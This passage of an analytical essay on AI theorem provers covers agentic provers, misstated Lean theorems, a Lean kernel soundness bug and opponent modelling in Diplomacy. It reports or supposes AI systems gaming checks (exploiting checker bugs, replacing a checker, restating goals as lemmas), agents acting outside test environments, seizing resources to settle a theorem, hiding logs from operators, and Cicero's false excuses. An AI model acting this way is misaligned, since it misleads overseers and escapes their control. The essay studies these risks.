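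Lean checks that a plan's lemmas are sufficient to prove the goal, but not that they are any easier to prove than the goal itself. LEAP therefore has a language model review each plan, a role similar to the critic's in NanoProof. When Kung and colleagues removed the reviewer for one hard problem from the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the prover unfolded the definitions in a goal to get a new lemma, then folded them up again and arrived at a "subgoal" identical to the original goal. Lean accepted every step. LEAP failed to solve the problem in eight runs without the reviewer, after solving it within two runs with the reviewer. This test covered only one problem, but the Nexus agents failed in a similar way, often moving the whole difficulty of a theorem into one unproven lemma that restated it.

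Gemini 3.1 Pro, writing complete proofs by itself without feedback, solved none of the twelve Putnam problems in 128 attempts at each, while LEAP solved all twelve. LEAP also proved the nine Erdős problems from AlphaProof Nexus without web search or reference proofs. These nine were a favourable selection, because another system based on the same model had already shown that they could be solved.

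LEAP does what people ordinarily call planning more than any other prover described so far. It writes a plan, has it criticised, stores the useful parts and changes its approach when it gets stuck. But its action space is small, because its tools are the Lean compiler and LeanSearch, a search engine for Mathlib, and its plan consists entirely of mathematical statements.

### Adding a shell

Other provers have wider access. *OEIS Open* gave general language models a shell, a text editor, Lean and SageMath, a program for mathematical calculation, and set them to work on the same 492 conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, the results were:

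| System | Share of the 492 conjectures resolved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, as DeepMind reported | 9% |

It would be tempting to credit the shell, but the language models differ too, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

A shell should help because it lets an agent run calculations that can show a claim is false. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds for every n from 0 to 39, so someone who checks a few cases by hand may start looking for a proof. A three-line program finds almost instantly that the claim fails at n = 40, where the value is 41 · 41. The Nexus team used a calculation similarly on a problem posed by the mathematician Ben Green. Its agent couldn't settle the intended version of the problem directly. A numerical calculation then suggested a counterexample,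 which the team stated in Lean and the agent proved correct. An agent with a shell could do that calculation itself.

*LEVER* (2026) combines such tools with the AND-OR search of the closed provers. When LEVER expands a goal, it starts a conversation with a language-model agent that can compile Lean code, search Mathlib, run Python, and read and write files. The conversation ends when the agent submits a file or reports that the goal is false. The search is structured much like NanoProof's, but a single step may include writing and running programs.

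General agents have also become the usual choice. *Turing Agent* (2026) lists several recent ones, including Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives an ordinary coding agent access to Lean, as well as a theorem search tool and other reasoning aids. Aarhus University, where one of the Nexus researchers works, describes the strongest current systems for research mathematics as typically "agentic harnesses" on leading language models. A harness is the software around a model that passes on its commands and returns the results. Specialised provers have also moved towards tool use. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the developers of Seed-Prover 1.5 trained the model itself to call tools.

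### Instructions and enforced limits

Developers can restrict an agent by telling it what to do or by building the software so that other moves have no effect.

AlphaProof Nexus contains both. Gemini's prompt includes an instruction to edit only between the markers, and a separate program checks that the original theorem is still intact. The prompt also includes an instruction not to move the core of a problem into one unproven lemma, but Tsoukalas and colleagues report that explicit instructions failed to prevent this. The failure only wasted computing time, because a sketch with an unproven lemma doesn't count as a proof.

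*MerLean-Prover* (2026) divides the work among roles with fixed permissions. One agent may edit the plan, another may edit the Lean code, and a third can only read the files and answer a true-or-false question. If the software enforces these limits, we can tell what each role can change without predicting what the model will try. In effect, each role has its own small set E.

An instruction makes some actions less likely, perhaps much less likely, but leaves them available. For an agent with a shell, the limits on available actions have to come from the machine's permissions, its network connection and the container in which it runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents with a machine-scored task and wider access had acted outside their test environment in July. Whether the action space is closed therefore depends on how the particular installation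 is built, and a claim that it is closed can turn out to be false.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof that this can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force.

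According to OpenAI, the agents used an unreleased model that was still in training. They could run code and read a cached copy of the internet, among other tools that the company doesn't list in full. OpenAI organised the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents running at once and reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes.

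Lean first appears in OpenAI's account after this point, when another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to formalise and verify the argument. The account doesn't mention whether the agents had used Lean earlier. Going by this account, the agents searched for the idea using informal mathematics, messages and code, and the formal proof came last. "Search in a formal proof space" therefore describes all of NanoProof's activity but perhaps only the final sixth of this project's elapsed time.

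People made several of the most important choices. OpenAI's staff picked the problems and gave groups of agents different versions of the question, so some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others looked for a breakdown. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was promising, so they moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had received such guidance.

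OpenAI's staff began the project because of their new model's strong performance and a rumour, which they heard on 1 September, that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to concern work on a related fluid problem by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method, and that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied the rumours about the origins of the Navier–Stokes proof. It also reports that the proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

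That dispute could hardly arise over NanoProof, because its search receives only a formal statement and Lean's output. When a prover can read the internet and its operators can redirect it mid-project, an idea may come from people or data as well as from search.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative certified that both the formal statement and the proof were correct, according to a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers and used an inert export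 of the proof, so that no program hidden in the source files could interfere.

The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines, which would take around 200 days to read at one line per second without stopping. Alpöge has not published a version for human readers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he described a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages as unreadable and said he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

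By Alpöge's account, the proof was a collaboration between him and Claude. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news report, dates the start of serious work to 6 October, the breakthrough to 15 November, and the proof of a more general form of the hypothesis to the next day. Alpöge steered the research towards an approach that began from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, which IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives as the square root of a quantity X in the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and he concedes that he has not mastered some of the mathematics it used.

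Far less is public about the system than about the result. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't specify the version of Claude. Press accounts also leave open whether Claude worked as one agent or many, what it could run, and what it could look up. We know that a human chose the approach to the search, but not much about the actions available to Claude.

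An earlier project gives some idea of what such a model may do besides proving things. In August, Claude produced a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function as an unintended by-product of a request to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Two mathematicians at the company, including Alpöge, then checked them. No list of tactics includes recommending a human check, because the effect of that recommendation depends on what another person decides to do.

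### What each system could reach

The following table lists what developers and press accounts report about the main systems. "Undisclosed" means the developer's account omits the detail, and "unreported" means press accounts omit it.

| System | Tools | Network access | Memory | Other agents | Who chose the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic | Edits to marked parts of a Lean file, Lean's error messages | None described | The file and its comments | Parallel copies that share nothing | DeepMind chose the problems, the agent chose the proof strategy |
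| AlphaProof Nexus, full | The same, plus AlphaProof | None described | Shared database of sketches and solved goals | Provers and raters | The same, with some prompts that told the agent to vary its approach |
| LEAP | Lean, search in Mathlib | No web search in the Erdős tests | Graph of plans and lemmas | A model that reviews plans | Researchers chose the problems, LEAP chose the lemmas |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system | Running code, reading web pages, others undisclosed | Cached copy of the internet, any live access undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 10,000 in the successful group | Staff chose problems and versions, moved agents and passed on ideas |
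| Claude with Alpöge | Lean, others unreported | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | Alpöge steered, Claude supplied key steps |

We know least about the systems with the most striking results, and we can't conclude that open access to the internet or a shell produced those results. OpenAI's model was newer than GPT-6 Astra and, according to the company, much more capable, and it ran on an enormous scale. Nobody has reported a test in which the same model attempts the same problem with and without the internet or a shell. For now, the best controlled evidence about what a prover needs comes from smaller systems such as LEAP and the basic Nexus agent, which did well with very few tools.

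"AI proves theorems" used to describe a program that sent tactics to a proof assistant. In 2026 it also describes a language model that edits one file in a sealed container, and thousands of agents that run code, read web pages and take direction from a company's staff, so the phrase no longer identifies which kind of system did the work. Lean's kernel checks all their proofs by the same rules and keeps no record of how they were found.

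## The goal: a proof the checker accepts and a state of the world

Someone who sets a prover to work on a theorem could describe its goal in four ways:

- the *intended theorem*: the claim that people have in mind is true;
- the *formal statement*: the code written to express that claim is true;
- *derivability*: the formal statement follows from the logic's axioms by its rules;
- *acceptance*: a particular program, running on a particular computer, reports that a proof of the statement is correct.

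The checker's acceptance of a proof is a physical event that happens at a certain time in a certain machine, and a power cut can prevent it. Whether the statement is derivable doesn't depend on anything that happens.

NanoProof's training rewards acceptance, because its rewards depend on what Lean and the interface program report. But a proof that passes nearly always proves what people meant, so a prover's ordinary successes don't show which of the four is its goal. The exceptions, where a proof passes without proving what people meant, are more informative.

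### Misstated theorems

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily a formal version goes wrong in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which he posted on his blog, Xena, on 12 November. With the letters changed, his example is:

```lean
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
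```

In Lean, the natural numbers `ℕ` include 0. The statement is therefore false, since x = y = z = 0 and n = 3 give 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean reports no error, because a false statement is still a statement. A prover could refute it in one line:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it would presumably find this immediately. It would then have settled the formal statement correctly without establishing anything about Fermat's Last Theorem.

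That mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove the misstated version. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is worse. On the Lean community's chat forum, Jason Rute (2025) mentions contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem. Suppose a file begins by assuming a natural number n with n < 0. No such number exists, and anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in a line or two. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and only a reader would notice that the theorem is worthless.

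Such errors are common enough that *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems stated in Lean, invites contributors to fix "misformalisations". They are harder to spot in advanced mathematics, where Mathlib often lacks the definitions a statement needs. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

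Another of Buzzard's examples is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because an error in defining one of these groups would probably leave the real group off the list, making the statement false and so impossible to prove. But the proof is no evidence against an error that makes the statement easier to prove than the real theorem.

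Sometimes the formal statement is fine but belongs to a different theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, 290 theorems came with code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. Someone who reads that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think Lean had checked the conjecture.

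### Truth, derivability and acceptance

A formal statement can be true without being derivable. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If Lean's logic is consistent, the arithmetical statement of its consistency is true, but a prover searching from the standard axioms will never find a proof of it. A user can make the proof trivial by adding the statement as an axiom. Derivability thus depends on the list of axioms, and Rute warns that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

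A proof can be valid even if no one has got a checker to accept it, because whether a theorem is derivable doesn't depend on how much memory a computer has. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

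### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The opposite failure happened in July 2026, when a checker accepted a statement that was not derivable. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`, the statement that is never true, and reported the bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in his *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) that the developers pushed a fix one hour later. Lean's release note (2026) dates the corrected version to the same day.

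The kernel did not check one part of certain data-type definitions, so it could accept a term that breaks the logic's rules. De Moura classes this as an implementation bug, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean. The bug was unrelated to the Collatz conjecture. Everything follows from `False`, so the same bug could have been used to "prove" that the conjecture is true. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had bugs of this kind.

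Accounts differ on what the case shows about independent checkers. The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Jonathan Brossard (2026), in the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, concludes that rechecking with an independent program was not enough to protect against this flaw. De Moura concludes that such rechecking still works. He says nanoda did make the check that Lean's kernel omitted, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug that the current version no longer had. The disproof exploited both that bug and the one in Lean's kernel.

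De Moura's account explains more than Brossard's, which doesn't mention that nanoda's bug was different or that a fix already existed. But Brossard's conclusion was correct for anyone who had relied on the older copy. Lean's release note recommends upgrading nanoda as well as Lean.

Lean has several other kernels, and according to its slides from June 2026, disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. But this assumes that people wrote the versions independently. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the bug in the official one because its developers had ported the relevant code.

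Search weakens the argument further. Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand, independently of the other. A false proof written by mistake would have a one-in-a-million chance of passing both. But a program that tries ten million false proofs and keeps whatever passes will keep about ten. Brossard quotes de Moura's comment that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

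### Is fooling the checker an action on the world?

An ordinary proof search can find a false proof that passes because of a bug in a program. NanoProof's search found 12 by trying tactics and keeping whatever worked, including tactics that closed a goal only because of an interface bug. Nothing in NanoProof represented that bug. The Collatz disproof also passed because of a bug, but that doesn't show that finding it involved steering the world rather than searching over strings.

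One possible test is how the bug is triggered. Lean's release notes distinguish bugs that can be exploited only from a program running in the same process as the kernel from bugs that survive when the proof is exported as plain data. A program in the kernel's process can interfere directly with the machine doing the checking, while an exported proof can only be read. Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug of the first kind, which Lean fixed on 22 July. The Collatz bug survived export, so by this test the disproof was still a string.

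I don't think... 

A forged cheque takes effect only by being read, but the forger chose every mark on it by predicting what the bank clerk would do. How a text takes effect therefore doesn't settle whether the search that produced it was planning over real-world outcomes. That depends on why the search selected that text.

A system that plans to fool a checker uses facts about a particular program that have nothing to do with logic, such as which version people run and which bugs it still has. One could test for this by telling the system, before it writes anything, that its users have switched to a checker without the bug, and not letting it test its proof. A system that had planned to exploit the bug would drop the trick. NanoProof couldn't use this information, and would detect that the trick no longer worked only when it ran the tactic.

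The Collatz disproof was probably not just luck, since a random false proof would be very unlikely to exploit unrelated bugs in two programs. De Moura reports that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. If the model did use that report to choose a proof that both checkers would pass, it was doing consequentialist planning on a very small scale, predicting the behavior of two programs rather than of society. But Kumar worked with the model, so the plan may have been partly or entirely his.

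### What the goal is about and what the search considers

A system's goal can be formal or physical, and so can the actions it considers in pursuit of that goal:

| | Considers only formal actions | Also considers physical actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal goal** | A closed prover | An AI that turns the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis |
| **Physical goal** | A program that outputs plans | A robot |

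Green's prover QA3 fits both cells of the bottom row. On its own it was a program that outputs plans, and with his box-pushing cart it formed a robot.

The AI that settles the Riemann hypothesis comes from a thought experiment. In the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, people ask an AI to prove the hypothesis, and it kills everyone by turning all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", material arranged for computing. The idea may go back to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* attributes to him a version in which the AI takes over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers, and notes that an AI built to make paper clips would take the same resources.

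*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom) uses the hypothesis to make the general point that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would seek the resources we depend on. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) calls this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals.

A formal goal can lead to physical actions. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of settling the hypothesis with the computers it has, and an 80% chance with ten times as many. If it can choose "first acquire more computers" and ranks plans only by their chance of success, it will choose that plan, regardless of how it affects other people. NanoProof doesn't have any such plan among the options it compares.

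A system with a narrow goal can still have reason to gather resources from the wider world. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose goals concern only what happens inside one small region of space. It would have reason to gather resources from far outside the region, because it could build computers there to calculate the best use of what is inside. The same argument applies to a mathematical goal, which is narrower still.

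Finding a proof might not stop an AI from seeking more resources either. As the Collatz case showed, a checker can be wrong, so an AI that cares about derivability could always become slightly more certain by building another computer and checking again. An AI that cares only about acceptance could more easily replace the checker with a program that accepts everything. An AI that cares about the theorem people intended has a reason to ask them what they meant. The four goals are nearly interchangeable in a closed prover, but they would lead an AI to take very different physical actions.

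The thought experiment makes the strong assumptions that the AI knows it can obtain more computers, has some way of doing so, and cares about little besides its goal. Bostrom states his thesis for "situated" agents, and he adds that agents without technology that makes resources easy to acquire may often find acquiring them not worth the effort. The thought experiment is about what an agent with such a goal and enough power would choose to do, so the actual proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which didn't require dismantling a planet, doesn't refute it.

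An agentic prover lies somewhere between the closed prover and the AI of the thought experiment. Its goal may be just as formal as NanoProof's, but a shell gives it physical actions to consider, though only ones that affect other computers. Its place in the table depends on which of these actions it considers, and we can't determine that from a list of its tools.

### A computer's memory as part of the world

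Even a closed prover steers the physical world under the definition Alex Flint gives in *The Ground of Optimization* (2020). An *optimizing system*, as he defines it, tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, the *basin of attraction*, towards a smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom even if someone nudges it on the way, while billiard balls are not, since a nudge changes where they come to rest. Flint doesn't require a mind, a model or an intention, and he counts a growing tree as an optimizing system.

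One of his examples is a short program that computes the square root of 2. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly applies the rule

```text
new x = x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)
```

From x = 1 the next value is 1.004, and the guesses climb towards 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the guesses come back down to 1.414. (Flint claims that this works for any number the computer can store, which isn't quite right. Overwriting the guess with −1 sends the program to −1.414.)

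Flint insists on describing this as a change in a physical object, not as movement along the number line. The configurations are arrangements of the atoms in the computer, and the targets are the arrangements in which certain memory cells hold the right answer. He does this because he wants to study complete systems, and the number line doesn't contain whatever is moving the guess.

The same description fits NanoProof. Its basin of attraction contains the arrangements of matter in which a working computer is searching for a proof it can find, and its targets are those in which the memory holds a finished proof. If somebody deletes half the search tree, the search grows new branches and continues. By Flint's definition, no search is purely formal, because every search that runs moves matter towards a target.

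This is correct, but it doesn't remove the difference between NanoProof and the AI in the thought experiment. Flint measures an optimizing system partly by its *robustness*, the range of disturbances it can recover from, and here the two systems are far apart even though both have a computer memory containing a proof as their target:

| Disturbance | NanoProof | The AI in the thought experiment |
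|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes half the search tree | Searches again | Searches again |
| Someone alters the theorem in memory | Works on the altered theorem | Has reason to prevent this or restore the original |
| Someone removes half the computers | Continues more slowly, if at all | Has reason to replace them |
| Someone cuts the power | Stops | Has reason to restore it |

Flint compares a ball in a valley with the same ball plus a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. The ball alone stops at a barrier, but the robot can lift it over. The robot doesn't change the target, but it greatly increases the number of obstacles the system can overcome. NanoProof can overcome obstacles inside its search, but almost none outside it.

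The definition also leaves out how a system chooses. NanoProof changes the contents of memory cells without any model of them, much as the ball reaches the bottom of the valley without a model of gravity. Consequentialist planning requires such a model, but Flint deliberately left that requirement out of the definition.

*Defining optimization*, from the research group Dovetail, acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Dovetail also notes that only some optimization is dangerous. A critical review posted below Flint's essay argues that his definition omits learning. According to the review, an agent can steer many different possible universes towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If we ignore learning and worry about optimization in general, we also have to include pandemics, since bacteria are "optimizing for infection".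 NanoProof has to handle theorems it has never seen, but always in the same universe, the one defined by Lean's rules.

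## Other agents: what a prover does not have to predict

Lean responds to a tactic in the same way whatever the prover is trying to achieve, and the storm that threatens the farmer's wheat doesn't change course because she has planned for it. People and institutions do respond to plans, and may try to stop the ones they dislike. If an AI system starts to acquire computers, for example, their owners may refuse, demand an explanation or switch the system off, depending on what they think it is trying to do.

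This is why models of other agents matter so much in risk arguments. A system that can't foresee resistance will probably fail when it meets some, but one that expects an operator to intervene after reading a certain log can persuade her that the log is harmless or make sure she never reads it. To plan a deception like this, the system needs some representation of what she believes, which a list of proof goals doesn't contain.

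### A proof as a winning strategy

There is a good case that proof search has an opponent too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* recounts, Leon Henkin suggested in the late 1950s that we can understand "for every" and "there is" as moves by two players, and Jaakko Hintikka extended the idea to "and" and "or". A proponent defends a statement and a challenger attacks it. The challenger chooses at "for every" and "and", and the proponent chooses at "there is" and "or". Take this statement about natural numbers:

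```text
for every x there is a y such that  x < y  and  y is even
```

This is one play of the game, next to the matching steps of a Lean proof:

| Part of the statement | Who chooses | One play | In Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| for every x | challenger | 7 | `intro x` |
| there is a y | proponent | 16 | `refine ⟨2 * x + 2, ?_, ?_⟩` |
| and | challenger | "16 is even" | two subgoals |

The proponent wins, because 16 is even. She would also have won with 8, but the rule "add 1" fails whenever the challenger picks an even number. The rule "double it and add 2" works against every choice, which makes it a *winning strategy*. The order of the quantifiers matters, because if the proponent had to name y before hearing x, the challenger could win by picking the same number for x.

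In the Lean proof, `intro x` makes x stand for whatever number the challenger picks. The next tactic gives the proponent's answer and leaves an AND node, with one subgoal for each half that the challenger might attack. Whole trees correspond in the same way, since a winning strategy needs only one reply at each of the proponent's turns but must cover all the challenger's moves, just as a proof needs only one tactic per goal but must close every subgoal. The depth-based reward that Kripner and Straka chose also corresponds to a challenger who always attacks where the proof takes longest.

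Hintikka's game is about truth, though, and a statement can be true without having a proof. Paul Lorenzen's dialogue games come closer to what a prover does. Their central restriction is that the proponent may assert a basic statement only if the opponent has already asserted it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dialogical Logic*, 2022).

To attack `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`, for example, the opponent asserts `P ∧ Q`, and the proponent answers with `Q ∧ P`. If the opponent then demands `Q`, the proponent can't assert it yet, so she demands the right half of `P ∧ Q`. The opponent has to answer `Q`, which the proponent repeats to win. The tactic `exact h.2` makes the same step in NanoProof's tree. In 1985 Walter Felscher proved that the proponent has a winning strategy for a formula in a game of this type exactly when the formula has a proof in intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every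 statement is either true or false.

### What the challenger lacks

*Logic and Games* criticizes the usual accounts of what the players in such games are trying to achieve. Hintikka cast the proponent as "Myself" and the challenger as a hostile Nature, but according to the entry, Nature's motives are irrelevant. Lorenzen called the opponent's moves "attacks", although some look more like help. For example, an examiner makes an exam easier by picking one half of a conjunction and asking the student to prove only that.

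The challenger's motives, beliefs and habits don't help the proponent prove the theorem, because a proof has to answer every challenge. Suppose she learns that her challenger nearly always picks odd numbers. In a single game, "add 1" would then probably win. In Lean, it leaves her to prove that x + 1 is even for every x, which is false.

This changes in games where a player must choose without seeing some of the earlier moves, which Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu studied. In one such game, the challenger secretly writes down 0 or 1, and the proponent wins if she names the same number. Neither player has a winning strategy, so she benefits from knowing that he usually writes 1, and he benefits from knowing that she knows this. In an ordinary proof, the prover can see all the hypotheses of each goal, so there is no hidden move to guess.

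The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes argues that deduction is fundamentally a dialogue in which a Skeptic questions each step, and that mathematicians have come to play the Skeptic's part themselves. She calls this the "built-in opponent". A prover careful enough to leave no gaps doesn't need a separate Skeptic. Human authors leave gaps and have to judge which ones their readers can fill. A closed prover doesn't have to judge this, because the kernel checks a complete proof term.

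### Chess and poker

A chess program has an actual opponent, who makes only one of the possible replies and wants the program to lose. But the program can choose its moves with very little information about this person. Suppose it can play a safe move that leads to a draw, or set a trap that wins unless the opponent finds the one good reply, which makes the program lose. Against a beginner who misses that reply nine times in ten, the trap is worth 0.9 points on average and the draw 0.5. A program that assumes the best reply values the trap at 0 and plays safe. It gives up some wins against beginners, but it doesn't have to estimate how skilled its opponent is.

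*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains why this works. In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain programs can in principle learn unbeatable play by playing against themselves. That includes two-player poker, despite its hidden cards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) says that poker requires at least an implicit model of other players, but also quotes Noam Brown's account of Libratus, the program he helped build, which beat top professionals in 2017. The professionals received a log of every hand the program had held at the end of each day and still lost, so its advantage can't have depended much on their not knowing how it played.

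### Cicero

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and no promise is binding. Armies often need another player's support, so a player who trusts nobody does badly.

Bakhtin and colleagues had already built a program that learned by self-play and was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. The same approach did poorly in games with several human players, even without messages, because its play didn't match what human allies expected. They therefore used records of 125,261 human games, about 40,000 of them with messages, to build Cicero, Meta's program for the full game.

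Cicero predicts what each player will do by combining that player's interests with human habits. If we hold the other players' behaviour fixed, its rule is

```text
probability of action a  ∝  τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )
```

τ(a) is the probability that a model trained to imitate people gives to the action, based on the board and the conversation so far. Q(a) is the action's value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habit. Suppose England has just promised to withdraw. The imitation model gives withdrawal a probability of 0.8 and attack 0.2, but attacking is worth slightly more to England (0.4 against 0.3). With these invented numbers, the prediction depends on λ as follows:

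| λ | Probability that England withdraws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 |

Cicero never explicitly classifies a message as honest or deceptive. It trusts a promise less when breaking it would pay.

The program then chooses its own move and a matching "intent", a set of planned actions for itself and the player it is talking to. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns the intent into a message. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that the English fleet will leave, and pulls its forces back. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its armies on the coast.

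Cicero also estimates how each candidate message would change the other players' moves, and filters out messages that would hurt its own position. This is consequentialist planning about people's reactions, although only inside a game.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, against 82 people who didn't know that they were playing a machine. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Compared with the other two kinds of program, it had to predict much more:

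| | Closed prover | Chess program | Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies it prepares for | All of them | The best legal one | The ones these players are likely to make |
| Facts about the other side that matter | None | The rules, and that it wants to win | Interests, habits, past conversations |
| Can messages change the outcome? | No | No | Yes |

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero often went silent when it was about to betray someone, because every honest message it drafted would have revealed the plan and the filter rejected them all. On the next turn it would write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". The excuse was false, but it often worked. Zijlstra thinks Cicero wrote this because people in the training data often say it after a silence. Bakhtin and colleagues state that Cicero did not model how its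 messages affected relationships over the course of a game, which suggests that the excuse was not a calculated attempt to repair trust.

Later work has moved to general language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) lets any such model play the full game. In one test, the model plays France against an alliance of every other power and has to win them over, although its instructions warn that they will expect manipulation. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label tactics such as reassurance, and examines which ones correlate with success. The same questions therefore apply to the kind of model that agentic provers are built on.

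### Provers that work with others

Agentic provers often work in groups, but they need to understand little about each other to divide up a proof. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open platform where anyone's AI agent can contribute to a shared formal proof. An agent can post a "proof-sketch", which reduces a hard theorem to smaller statements for other agents to prove. Once Lean has checked a lemma, any agent can use it without knowing who proved it or why, and it is sound even if the contributor meant to sabotage the project. A Diplomacy player who is offered support, by contrast, has to judge the other player's intentions before relying on it.

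Lean can't check informal messages, such as the 2.7 million that OpenAI's agents exchanged while working on Navier–Stokes. An agent that reads "this approach looks hopeless" has to decide how much to believe it. It may only need to know how reliable the sender has been, much as one can rely on a thermometer without attributing beliefs to it.

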